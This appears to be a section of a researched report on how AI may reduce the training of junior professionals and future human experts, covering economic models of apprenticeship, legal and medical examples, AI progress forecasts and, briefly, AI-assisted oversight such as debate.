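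AI can also do some of the teaching. In a trial at Harvard, Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught 194 physics students one lesson with an AI tutor at home and another in a class built around discussion and problem-solving. The students learned about twice as much from the tutor, and most spent less time on it. The researchers had instructed the tutor to take students through each problem one step at a time instead of giving the answer.

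Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of AI help on learning depends on how the tool is designed. They gave nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than students with only their books, but scored 17 percent lower on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints prepared by teachers produced a larger gain in practice, and its users scored about the same on the exam as students with only their books.

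AI has also taught a professional skill. Fazlollahi and colleagues (2022) had 70 medical students practise removing a brain tumour on a simulator. Students who received feedback from an AI performed better than those taught remotely by an expert. A later analysis found that the AI had taught them to be careful but, as a side effect, had made them slower. An automated tutor improves the aspects of performance its designers chose to measure, which may not include all the ones that matter.

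All these trials lasted hours or weeks and taught beginners. They support the idea that AI could shorten early training, but none tested whether it could replace the years a junior professional spends handling real cases under supervision.

### Lawyers and document review

In an American lawsuit, each side must usually give the other the documents that bear on the case. A large company may have millions of emails, and someone has to decide which are relevant and which are confidential between lawyer and client. For decades, big law firms gave this work to new lawyers. Hosseini and Lichtinger use it as an example of the routine but mentally demanding entry-level tasks that AI is likely to take over.

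Suppose a case involves 100,000 documents and a junior lawyer reads 50 an hour. Reviewing them all takes 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person. If an AI system makes the first pass and lawyers check only the 5,000 documents it flags as relevant or doubtful, the work takes 100 hours. This saves the client a great deal of money but deprives the junior of 1,900 hours of reading.

By reading thousands of a company's emails in those hours, juniors learned how its managers talked when worried and noticed when a chain of messages stopped abruptly. They also learned what most irrelevant documents look like, which helps in judging whether an AI system has thrown away something important. The 5,000 documents that the AI passes on give little practice at this, because the AI has already removed nearly all the clearly irrelevant ones.

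This account is plausible, but it rests mainly on what senior lawyers remember about their own training. Many of them also remember the work as mind-numbing, and the fifteen-hundredth hour surely taught less than the first. Long before ChatGPT, firms had started sending document review to cheaper temporary lawyers instead of their juniors. In 2012 a federal judge in New York approved the use of software that learns from lawyers' decisions on some of the documents how to sort the rest. If document review were essential to a lawyer's judgement, lawyers trained since then should be noticeably worse, and nobody has shown that they are.

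Generative AI goes further, because it can also do the tasks that replaced document review in juniors' work, such as summarising testimony, searching for earlier cases and drafting briefs. Juniors could still learn from research and drafting when their firm automated only document review, but they have fewer tasks left to learn from if it automates those too.

Some errors in a legal brief drafted by AI take more experience to catch than others. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited case exists. Lawyers now make this check because courts have punished those who filed invented citations, according to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026). It takes more experience to see that a real case does not support the argument, or that a later decision weakened it. Noticing that the brief omits the best argument takes even more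 experience, because nothing on the page is wrong.

A firm could keep part of the old training at modest cost. In the example, it could give the junior 2,000 documents chosen at random and ask for a decision on each before revealing the AI's, which would take 40 hours. If the two disagreed on 5 percent, a senior lawyer would have 100 documents to discuss with the junior. The junior would get feedback on every disagreement, which few people received during 2,000 hours of ordinary review. The firm would also learn how often the AI was wrong, which is why careful firms already check samples of discarded documents. Clients might not pay for the extra time.

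It is too early to see an effect on the number of lawyers. About 93 percent of the Americans who graduated from law school in 2024 had jobs ten months later, a record, according to the National Association for Law Placement. But large firms recruit students about two years ahead, so many of these graduates had accepted their jobs before ChatGPT was released.

Lovett proposes three conditions that together make a profession vulnerable. AI must do the work from which beginners learned, and that learning must be hard to provide outside a job. Employers must also depend on a shared pool of experts. Any employer can hire from this pool without training anyone, but the pool shrinks if employers stop taking on beginners. In law, AI can already do much of the document review and research, and firms can hire experienced lawyers trained by other firms. But some of the learning could move outside the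 job, because law schools already run clinics and mock trials and could teach more of the craft if employers stopped teaching it.

### From fewer juniors to fewer experts

Researchers have measured junior employment and how well some people perform with the AI off. Neither measurement shows that there will be too few senior experts in 2036. Lovett argues that AI could deplete whole professions, but calls this a prediction that evidence could still refute.

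The table shows how the effects could add up in the profession of 1,000 people described earlier, where 4 percent normally leave and 40 people qualify each year. The table adds three effects in turn. First, 19 percent fewer people qualify each year, a figure taken from the ADP study. Second, one in five of those who do qualify never learns to find errors without AI. Third, another 1 percent of the capable experts lose that ability each year. The last two figures are invented because nobody has measured them for any profession.

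| Assumption | Experts able to check unaided after 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 19 percent fewer entrants | 936 | 866 |
| Also, one entrant in five never learns to check unaided | 882 | 751 |
| Also, 1 percent more lose the skill each year | 807 | 622 |

Years are counted from when the first smaller class qualifies. A fall in hiring alone makes little difference for a decade, because most of the experts are already in the profession. If hiring recovered after three years, the profession would be only about 22 people short. The larger losses come from the changes in skill, for which the evidence is weakest. A count of licensed professionals would not show those losses.

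Several things could prevent even the first of these losses. Young people who cannot find a job now may enter the profession later. Those who do get in may stay longer, as the French figures suggest, or learn faster with a good AI tutor. The profession may also need fewer experts.

Cao describes how a shortage of experts could make itself worse. In Cao's model, checking is worthwhile only if its reliability, multiplied by the difference in value between good and poor work, exceeds its cost. If a check is 50 percent reliable and the difference is $2,000, the check is worth up to $1,000. If senior experts become scarce and charge $1,200, the organisation stops checking, which removes one of the remaining reasons to train people who can do it.

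A better test of the prediction would follow individuals. Gan and Gan propose linking records of the work people do to repeated tests of how well they find errors without AI. A law firm or hospital could start with the people it hired in 2026 and have useful results within two or three years, long before any of them became senior.

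## Would the market pay to train enough experts?

If experts become scarce, their pay should rise, which should persuade more people to train. How well this works depends on who pays for the training. In many professions, beginners have paid for much of their training by accepting low wages for routine work, and AI is making that work less valuable. Most economists who have modelled the problem expect some training to survive, but they disagree about how much and about whether governments can improve on the result.

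### Why trainees pay for their own training

In 1964 the economist Gary Becker distinguished skills that are useful to only one employer from general skills, which are useful to many. Knowing one hospital's records system has little use elsewhere, but a radiologist who can spot a small pneumothorax can do so in any hospital. If a hospital pays to teach that skill, a rival that paid nothing for the training can offer the radiologist a higher salary. The first hospital must match the offer or lose the radiologist, and either way it does not recover the cost.

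Becker concluded that firms will not pay for general training, but that people may still get enough of it. Trainees keep the benefit, so they have good reason to pay for it themselves, usually by accepting low wages. In practice, firms do pay for some general training. *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) lists explanations from earlier research, such as a lack of competing employers or rivals' inability to tell how well someone has been trained. The bigger difficulty is that trainees often have no money and cannot borrow against their future skill, because banks do not accept it as collateral.

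Routine work gets around this difficulty. The economist Luis Garicano explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that a law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, which covers the associate's salary during the years of learning. *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2019) found that employers do best when apprentices work inefficiently hard for little or no pay. Kellogg Insight's *Why Do Trainees Get Stuck with So Much Grunt Work?* (2018) gives the example of medical residents, who may spend much of their time drawing blood or processing paperwork.

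Suppose a junior does routine work that would otherwise cost a firm $100,000 a year, and supervising the junior costs $30,000. The firm can pay the junior up to $70,000 without losing money. If AI can do the same work for $40,000, the most the firm can pay falls to $10,000. If AI can do it for $5,000, the junior would have to pay the firm $25,000 a year to have the job.

The training could still be a good investment. Suppose it takes three years and leads to a salary of $200,000, while another career would pay $80,000 throughout. At the lowest AI price, the junior pays the firm $75,000 and gives up $240,000 in earnings. Ignoring interest, the higher salary would make up for both in less than three years. But few graduates could pay $75,000 on top of three years' living costs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will increasingly have to set aside time for practice that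 used to come with the job.

### How far an expert outperforms AI

Garicano and Luis Rayo asked when a firm would still profit from training people. In their 2013 model, an expert teaches a novice who has no money and can leave at any time. If the expert taught everything at once, the novice would leave without paying. The expert therefore teaches gradually, and novices hand over all their output in return for learning more.

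Call a fully trained person's yearly output 1 and the interest rate *r*, and suppose training lasts *T* years. A novice who already produces *y* a year could leave and keep *y* every year, which is worth *y*/*r* today. A novice who stays keeps nothing until training ends, then 1 every year. At time *t*, that prospect is worth e^(−r(T−t))/r, where e is Euler's number, about 2.72. The expert teaches just enough at each moment to make the two options equal:

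novice's output at time t = e^(−r(T−t))

The expert collects this output during training. Valued at the start, each year's output is worth the same amount, e^(−rT), because later output is larger but has to be discounted more. Over *T* years:

expert's gain = T × e^(−rT)

Longer training gives the expert more years of payment but makes each year's payment smaller. The expert gains most when T = 1/r, which is five years at an interest rate of 20 percent. The expert then teaches the novice enough for free at the start to produce 1/e, or about 37 percent, of an expert's output, and sells the rest of the training. That percentage is the same at any interest rate.

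A novice who knows less than the AI produces nothing the firm needs, so the free part of the training must now take the novice past the AI's level. If that level is below 37 percent of an expert's output, the expert would have taught that much for free anyway, and AI does not harm the bargain. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) therefore finds that training is at least as profitable as before AI if a full expert produces more than e (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who just outperforms AI.

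Below the threshold, the firm has less knowledge left to sell, so training becomes shorter and less profitable. The table applies the 2013 formula to lower ratios, assuming AI does not change what an expert produces.

| Expert's output ÷ output of a novice who just outperforms AI | Length of training, compared with before AI | Firm's gain from training, compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 or more | 100% | 100% |
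| 2 | 69% | 94% |
| 1.5 | 41% | 73% |
| 1.2 | 18% | 41% |

A firm can keep training beginners after the ratio falls below 2.72. At a ratio of 2, it has lost only 6 percent of its gain. It stops training when the gain no longer covers the cost of recruiting beginners and getting them started. As Garicano (2025) points out in *AI and the Future of Talent*, training is therefore most at risk where that cost is high.

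AI can also raise the ratio by making experts more productive. If a law partner produces $400,000 a year and AI can match a novice who produces $100,000, the ratio is 4. If the AI improves to match a novice who produces $200,000, the ratio falls to 2. But if the improved AI also helps the partner produce $600,000, the ratio is 3. Rayo describes this as a race between the two effects in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026). To see which effect is larger, a firm would have to compare what its best-trained people produce using AI with what AI produces alone.

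Shorter training is partly good in this model, because experts were deliberately prolonging it. The harm comes if firms stop offering training. A more serious problem for oversight is that the ratio measures output the firm can sell. A radiologist who agrees with the AI on 3,000 scans and catches a dangerous error on the next adds little to ordinary output, so the ratio could be close to 1 even if the error would have killed someone.

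Rayo suggests that trainees could agree to work for lower pay after qualifying, or that governments could offer grants or loans, but thinks it more reasonable for universities to teach students enough to outperform AI before they start work. That would spare firms the cost of the earliest training, but it would not give them more knowledge to sell, which is how they profit in the model.

### Learning from less skilled experts

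*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) shows that automation could damage training even if every junior keeps a job. In the model, people work for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each expert needs a fixed amount of routine work, *N*. Machines do an amount *I*, and the expert hires novices to do the rest. Every novice works for one expert and ends up with the same level of skill. Wages cannot fall below zero.

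Each working expert hires more than one novice, so there are not enough novices for everyone, and only the more skilled experts can afford to hire. Their skills then spread to a larger share of the next generation. In the long run, output is multiplied in each period by:

growth factor = (N − I)^θ

The number θ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when exceptional experts are more common. If machines take over more routine work, *I* rises and each top expert trains fewer novices. The other novices work for less skilled experts who previously could not afford to hire, and they learn less.

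In one illustration, Ide sets *N* at 2.7, *I* at 1 and θ at 0.5, with machines twice as productive as novices. Output then grows by 30 percent per period. If *I* rises to 1.3 and we ignore the cost of the machines, output jumps by 36 percent at once, but growth falls to 18 percent. The more automated economy's output is still 12 percent higher after two periods, but 8 percent lower after four. The discount rate in the illustration suggests periods of about ten years, so the loss would take about 40 years to appear. Different numbers could make that delay much shorter or longer.

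Novices would be willing to pay to work for the best experts, because what they learn would raise their later earnings. But without savings or credit, they can at most work for free. Top experts therefore have no reason to consider the full value of the training places they cut.

The result reverses if AI lets top experts run enough extra projects to hire more novices in total. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, but direct evidence on who now learns from whom is scarce. The model also assumes skill passes only between people who work together. Garicano describes a study of 5,179 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant spread experts' methods to novices and raised the novices' productivity by 34 percent. If AI can teach legal or medical judgement in the same way, it will matter less which expert a beginner works for.

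### Can junior pay fall far enough?

*The Broken Job Ladder* (Zhang, 2026) gives the clearest account of how a shortage might correct itself. In its model, firms can buy routine work from a machine or give it to juniors, and only juniors who have done such work under supervision become seniors. When AI becomes cheap, firms hire fewer juniors. Seniors then become scarcer and their pay rises, so graduates are willing to accept lower starting pay to become seniors, which makes juniors worth hiring again.

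If junior pay can fall freely, the supply of seniors never runs out. Poaching does little damage, because trainees have paid for their training through lower wages and keep the benefit when they change employers. But in a field that takes ten years to train for, graduates would have to foresee the rise in senior pay long before they could earn it.

Even with flexible pay and easy credit, automating junior work may leave fewer experts. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) shows that this automation moves pay from the start of a career to later years. If junior pay falls by $10,000 a year and senior pay rises by the same amount, a student who prefers money sooner is worse off, and some students will choose another career. When the automation saves little money, the loss of experienced workers outweighs the saving, and long-run output falls.

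In Asriyan and colleagues' model, any policy that prevented this fall would make someone worse off. Today's seniors, for example, gain from higher senior pay without having worked for the lower junior pay. So a fall in the number of experts does not prove that the market has failed.

Zhang finds that the market fails when junior pay cannot fall far enough. Graduates have to live on wages, savings and what they can borrow, and the law limits unpaid work. In the earlier example, the firm could pay $10,000 a year once AI did the junior's work for $40,000. If a graduate needs $40,000 a year to live on, the firm has to cover the other $30,000 a year, or $90,000 over three years.

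Suppose each trained senior who stays later earns the firm $200,000 more than the senior's pay. If half leave for rivals, the firm can expect an average of $100,000 per person trained, which still justifies the training. But a manager who plans to move on soon may count each future dollar as 50 cents. That manager sees a return of $50,000, which is too little to justify the training, and hires nobody. Either poaching or a short-sighted manager alone would leave the expected return at $100,000, and the firm would still train people.

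Some firms keep training even then, because rising senior pay makes a trained person worth more. But the number of seniors can fall so low that the economy is worse off than if AI had never arrived. Zhang adds that the best response to AI would still be to train fewer people than before, so policy should not aim to restore the old number of junior jobs.

The paper compares three remedies, each with different practical problems.

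| Remedy | Who pays for the training | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Loans that let trainees live on very low pay | The trainee, later | Private lenders have no collateral, and the trainee bears the risk that AI will make the skill worthless |
| Subsidies to employers for verified training | The public | Somebody has to check that juniors are learning, not just employed |
| University residencies | The trainee through tuition, and firms through fees for finished work | Supervision is expensive, and trainees still need student loans |

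Loans are the cheapest remedy if a lack of money is the only obstacle, because they let trainees make the bargain they would have made with flexible pay. Subsidies can work where lending is impossible. A subsidy paid during training works however little the manager values future money. If the government pays only when the junior qualifies, covering a loss of $90,000 would take $180,000 for a manager who values a future dollar at 50 cents, and $900,000 for one who values it at 10 cents. According to Silicon Continent, Singapore already has a subsidy of this general kind, the SkillsFuture scheme, which refunds up to 90 percent of wage costs when firms provide certified training.

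In a university residency, graduates would do routine work for sponsoring firms under the university's supervision. The firms would pay for the work, and tuition would cover the remaining cost. Zhang favours this arrangement because students can borrow for tuition more easily than for living on a tiny wage, and because universities already certify what students learn. But firms will pay less for the work as AI gets cheaper. If AI could do the same work for $5,000 a year and supervision cost $30,000, tuition would be $25,000 a year, on top of living costs.

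Neither loans nor residencies remove the risk that AI will improve again before the trainee qualifies. Zhang's main results concern a single fall in the price of routine work, whereas a student who borrows in 2026 could face several. A loan whose repayments depend on later income would shift some of this risk to the lender, who would presumably want the government to share it.

### Expertise as a commons

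Lovett compares a profession's expertise to a common pasture. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the profit but shares the damage to the grass with the other herders. Likewise, a firm that stops hiring juniors keeps all the savings but shares the resulting shortage of experts with every other employer. A firm that employs 1 percent of the profession bears roughly 1 percent of the shortage it causes.

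Employers used to train new experts without intending to, because they needed juniors to do junior work. If they stop hiring juniors, the supply of experts changes little at first because training takes years. Lovett estimates that if firms eliminate entry-level jobs starting in 2023, the effect on the supply of experienced workers will appear between 2030 and 2045.

The comparison is imperfect because experts own their skills and charge for them, whereas nobody owns the grass on a common. An employer that trains nobody must still pay the going rate for experienced staff, and that rate rises in a shortage, which encourages more people to train. Lovett gives little weight to this correction, which is central to Zhang's argument. Lovett's argument is more convincing where the correction fails, either because beginners cannot afford to train or because employers don't discover that they need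 experts until an emergency, when it is too late to train any.

Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, identify another way the correction can fail. In their model, how fast juniors learn depends on how much work all the firms in an industry leave to people. A single junior who offers to work for less can't change that amount. The same AI at the same price can therefore lead to two outcomes. In one, skilled managers use AI to create new kinds of work, and juniors learn enough from it to become skilled managers themselves. In the other, AI takes over most of the existing work and juniors learn little or nothing.

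A general tax on AI could make matters worse, because AI can have either effect. Afrouzi and colleagues would instead tax the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidise, at the same rate, spending on creating and maintaining new ones. But a tax office would struggle to tell the two apart when a firm uses one AI system for both.

Lovett suggests that professions govern themselves, citing the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's finding that communities have often preserved shared resources by monitoring use and punishing abuse. A professional body could, for instance, require each large firm to train a minimum number of juniors. Lovett expects medicine and engineering to hold up better than software, financial analysis and legal research, because their rules on supervised practice are stricter and their failures are more visible.

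### Observations that would decide between the models

The four main arguments differ on what would stop firms from training people, so they lead to different predictions about the job market. Some of the predictions below are inferences from the models.

| Argument | What reduces training | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Garicano and Rayo | AI leaves firms too little knowledge to sell | Training gets shorter first, and disappears where experts add least to AI |
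| Ide | Top experts need fewer novices | Junior jobs remain, but more of them are at less distinguished firms |
| Zhang | Beginners cannot afford to work for low enough pay | Junior pay stops falling, and hiring drops most where graduates have little wealth or credit |
| Lovett | Employers rely on others to train | Hiring drops most in professions with weak licensing, and least where one employer dominates |

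Three of the four arguments would lead us to expect the fall in junior hiring since 2022, and the fourth is compatible with it, so the fall does not help us choose between them. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work is a rival explanation. The fall may also be temporary. In the model from *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026), firms freeze junior hiring when AI makes workers more productive, then may swing between too many and too few juniors before returning to their old proportions.

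Pay would be more informative. If junior pay falls, senior pay rises and junior hiring then recovers, the market is correcting itself roughly as Zhang describes. If junior pay holds steady while hiring keeps falling, beginners have probably reached the lowest pay they can live on. The evidence on industrial robots fits the first case only in part. Asriyan and colleagues found that in American industries where robots mainly took over junior tasks, older workers' pay rose relative to younger workers' pay. Employment in those industries also fell more and the average worker got older, so the higher pay for experience had not brought young workers back.

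A government could test whether a lack of credit keeps graduates out of training by offering loans to a random half of those who want to enter a profession. If many more of them found training posts than the other half, lack of money was the obstacle. If the loans made no difference, it would be more likely that AI had left too little worth teaching, or that individual juniors could not influence how firms organised their work. To test Ide's argument, researchers would instead have to follow where juniors go, since a count of jobs would not show the change.

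### Benefits that employers do not collect

In all these models, an expert's value is what they produce, but an employer will pay only for the share of that value it can collect. Much of the benefit of oversight goes to other people. When a radiologist catches a pneumothorax that the AI missed, the patient gains far more than the hospital.

Suppose an engineer who checks AI-designed buildings costs a firm $250,000 a year and prevents, on average, $600,000 of harm. If the firm would have paid for only $200,000 of that harm, through repairs and lawsuits, it will not hire the engineer. Each such decision lowers the pay that students expect, so fewer of them train. Loans would not help, because they make training easier without creating jobs.

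Stricter liability would help by making the firm pay for more of the harm. If the firm had to pay for $300,000 of it instead of $200,000, hiring the engineer would be worthwhile. Liability works poorly for disasters so large that the firm would go bankrupt before paying, and for harm that nobody can trace to a particular error.

A legal requirement for a human check creates demand more directly. Medicare already does this in radiology by requiring a licensed physician to do the final reading of a scan. But Medicare pays for the reading whether or not the physician catches anything, so the rule could keep many radiologists employed after their checks had stopped being useful. To set such a requirement sensibly, a government needs to know how many errors people still catch that AI would miss.

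## How much human checking will AI need in ten years?

A student who entered medical school in 2026 will start work as a specialist in about 2036. How much AI output will need human checking by then depends partly on how fast AI improves, and informed people disagree about that by decades. Better AI makes work cheaper, so people will ask for more of it and there will be more to check. But better AI also makes fewer mistakes and can take over some of the checking, so the need for human checking also depends on which effect is larger.

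### Forecasts of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of a panel that included AI scientists, economists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction). The panel made forecasts about AI that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

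Other people answered narrower questions. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a simple model of when AI will do nearly all AI research and development. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of the American public with those of Anthropic staff.

| Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
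| Panel experts | When will AI outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if it does so before 2100? | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | The same | 2047 |
| Panel experts | When will AI complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time? | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | The same | 2028 |
| Kwa's model | When will AI do 99 percent of AI research and development? | About 2032 |
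| Anthropic staff | Will AI be able to do at least 80 percent of your current work by 2030? | More than half said yes |
| US workers | The same | 5 percent said yes |
| Anthropic staff | Will AI be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 91 percent said yes |
| US adults | The same | 39 percent said yes |

Assuming the milestone happens at all, the median expert put the chance of reaching it by 2039 at 25 percent and by 2065 at 75 percent. Multiplying these by the 80 percent chance that it happens gives overall chances of roughly 20 percent and 60 percent. On these figures, such AI probably won't exist when the medical student qualifies, but it probably will before the student retires.

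The year 2050 is a poor planning date for any single profession, because the question requires AI to outperform people in every occupation. AI could outperform tax lawyers or radiologists many years before it outperforms people in the last remaining occupation.

Anthropic's staff and the public may both be right about work in 2030, because each person answered about their own job. Many people at an AI company write code, which AI does well. Among those who use AI at work, 59 percent of the staff and 26 percent of the public told Sacher and colleagues that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI. The staff have also seen more of the technology than most people, but they have a financial interest in its success.

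Asking more experts would not remove the uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, so even a government that knew which expert to trust would face a wide range of dates.

### From test results to real work

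METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

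A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, so someone has to check its work to find the failures. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are also self-contained, so 27 hours is how long they would take a new recruit, not someone who already knows the project. A 27-hour horizon therefore does not mean that AI can replace an employee for 27 hours.

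In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that METR's time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. At the reported pace, a factor of 2.3 is about four months of progress, which hardly matters to someone planning for 2036.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from test scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the projected horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed. Closing that gap would take about five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's pace. But Naam also found the gap widening, so AI is improving more slowly at real work than on the tests. If the horizon for real work doubles once a year, those five doublings will take five years.

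Short-range forecasts have mostly been too cautious, though not always by as much as it seemed. The panel's experts expected a horizon of 3.4 hours at 80 percent success by the end of 2026. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. In January, Cotra predicted a 50 percent horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but decided by March that this was much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 27 hours reported in November is close to the original prediction, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

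The panel also answered before the release of a METR report on AI research at Anthropic that led some forecasters to change their views. In November, Davidson (2026) concluded in *Updates from METR report* that AI was better at AI research, and improving faster, than he had realised. The panel's median dates might be earlier if it answered again now.

### Why cheap work could need more checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* makes the strongest case that expert checkers will become more valuable. Computing power and recorded knowledge keep reducing the cost of producing an answer, but checking still takes a person's time. The paper represents the cost of a check as:

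cost of checking = expert's pay × time until an error shows ÷ expert's experience

Checking a decision costs more when its result takes longer to appear, because someone remains responsible for the decision until then. A programmer learns within seconds that a program will not run, but an investor may wait years to learn that a company was a bad choice. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often judge the result without waiting for it. But if an expert with twice the experience takes half as long and charges three times as much per hour, each check costs 50 percent more.

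But an organisation will skip a check that costs more than the organisation itself would gain. So if the argument is right, the need for experts will grow, but the number of jobs for them may not.

The paper's "missing junior loop" is the loss of beginners' practice described earlier, expressed as a formula:

yearly change in experience = learning rate × study^γ × practice^(1−γ) − experience that fades

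γ, between 0 and 1, is the relative importance of study. Practice includes real and simulated work, but simulated work counts for less if it is unrealistic. Suppose study and practice matter equally (γ = 0.5) and AI cuts a junior's practice from 40 hours a week to 10. The junior learns half as fast. If an hour of simulation teaches half as much as an hour of real work, the junior would need 60 hours of simulation a week to replace the lost 30.

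Nobody has measured these numbers for a real profession. Also, under the formula, an hour of simulation can never teach more than an hour of real work, which seems too pessimistic for rare cases that an archive can supply in large numbers.

Even if checking becomes the step that limits output, a profession could need fewer people. Suppose engineers produce 1,000 reports a year, each taking ten hours to write and one hour to check, and AI then takes over all the writing. The table shows how many hours of expert time remain under different assumptions.

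| Who does the work | Reports a year | Hours of expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers write and check every report | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| AI writes, engineers check every report | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| AI writes, engineers check every report | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| AI writes and clears 95 percent, engineers check the rest | 20,000 | 1,000 |

With 5,000 reports, checking takes five times as many hours as before, yet the profession needs fewer than half as many engineers. The number of reports would have to rise elevenfold to keep as many engineers busy as before. Growth on that scale is conceivable for software, but the number of patients limits how many scans a hospital can use.

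The same paper gives a reason high demand for a particular kind of check may not last. When an expert corrects an AI system, the correction becomes training data that helps the next system avoid the mistake. An expert who refuses to supply this data achieves little, because a competitor can supply it.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics has gone furthest in replacing human checkers. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program then tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic. If the proof passes, nobody has to read the steps to know that they are correct. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard some problems are for computers, and that the refutation included a Lean proof.

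People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. This can take expertise, but a statement is usually much shorter than its proof. They also have to read any proof that nobody has put into formal language. Earlier that month OpenAI had posted 722 mathematical manuscripts, and the Xena Project, which promotes formal proof, found that about 45 percent came with code that a computer could check, which left roughly 400 without it. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch.

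Formal proof works less well where the hard part is judging whether a description fits the world. A program can prove that a bridge design will carry every load in its specification, but not that the engineers measured the soil correctly or thought of every load. In medicine and law, much of the work is deciding what the facts are, so formal proof will probably replace only a small part of the checking there.

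### Doctors with AI against AI alone

Several studies have compared doctors, doctors using AI, and AI alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) randomly gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, for written cases. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff et al., 2025) tested a Google model and 20 doctors on 302 difficult published cases, counting an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the first ten suggestions. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025) tested 70 doctors with a system that compared their reasoning with its own and pointed out disagreements.

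| Study | Doctors with ordinary resources | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | About 90% |
| McDuff and colleagues | 44% | 52% | 59% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |

AI alone scored highest in each study, although its lead over doctors using AI in the study by Everett and colleagues could have been due to chance. The scores measure different things, so they cannot be compared across rows. The models tested are also well behind those available in late 2026.

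In a reported result from Microsoft, an AI system correctly diagnosed 80 to 85.5 percent of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 doctors averaged 20 percent. But Margondai and colleagues point out that the journal selects extremely unusual cases, and the doctors were generalists who were not allowed to search the internet or consult colleagues.

All these tests used written cases, in which someone had already examined the patient and decided which facts to record. A real patient may leave out the most important symptom. The tests are therefore stronger evidence for using AI to suggest diagnoses than for removing the doctor.

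Simple arithmetic shows how a competent doctor can make a good system worse. A doctor helps by correcting wrong answers and does harm by overruling right ones:

change in accuracy = (AI's error rate × share of errors corrected) − (AI's success rate × share of right answers overruled)

Suppose a doctor corrects half of an AI's errors and wrongly overrules 5 percent of its right answers. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time, adding the doctor raises accuracy to 86 percent. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, adding the same doctor lowers accuracy to about 93 percent, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overrule.

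This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. If each error the doctor corrects would have done ten times as much harm as each error the doctor introduces, the doctor is still well worth having at 95 percent. Hospitals therefore need to know which errors doctors catch as well as how many.

Margondai and colleagues also discuss a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Adding a person tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better, which agrees with the arithmetic. Most of the experiments used simple systems that predate today's models, and their results varied greatly, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

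### AI judges and their limits

If people are too slow or too inaccurate to check AI, another AI could do it, but both systems might make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 10 percent of cases. If a checker whose mistakes are unrelated to the system's misses one error in ten, 1 percent of cases end up with an undetected error. If the checker learned from similar data and misses six errors in ten, 6 percent do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that cheap AI checking could make organisations more confident without making them much safer.

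Researchers are therefore developing scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge well alone. In one method, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this by asking people questions about stories they were not allowed to read. People chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after following a debate, compared with 60 percent without one.

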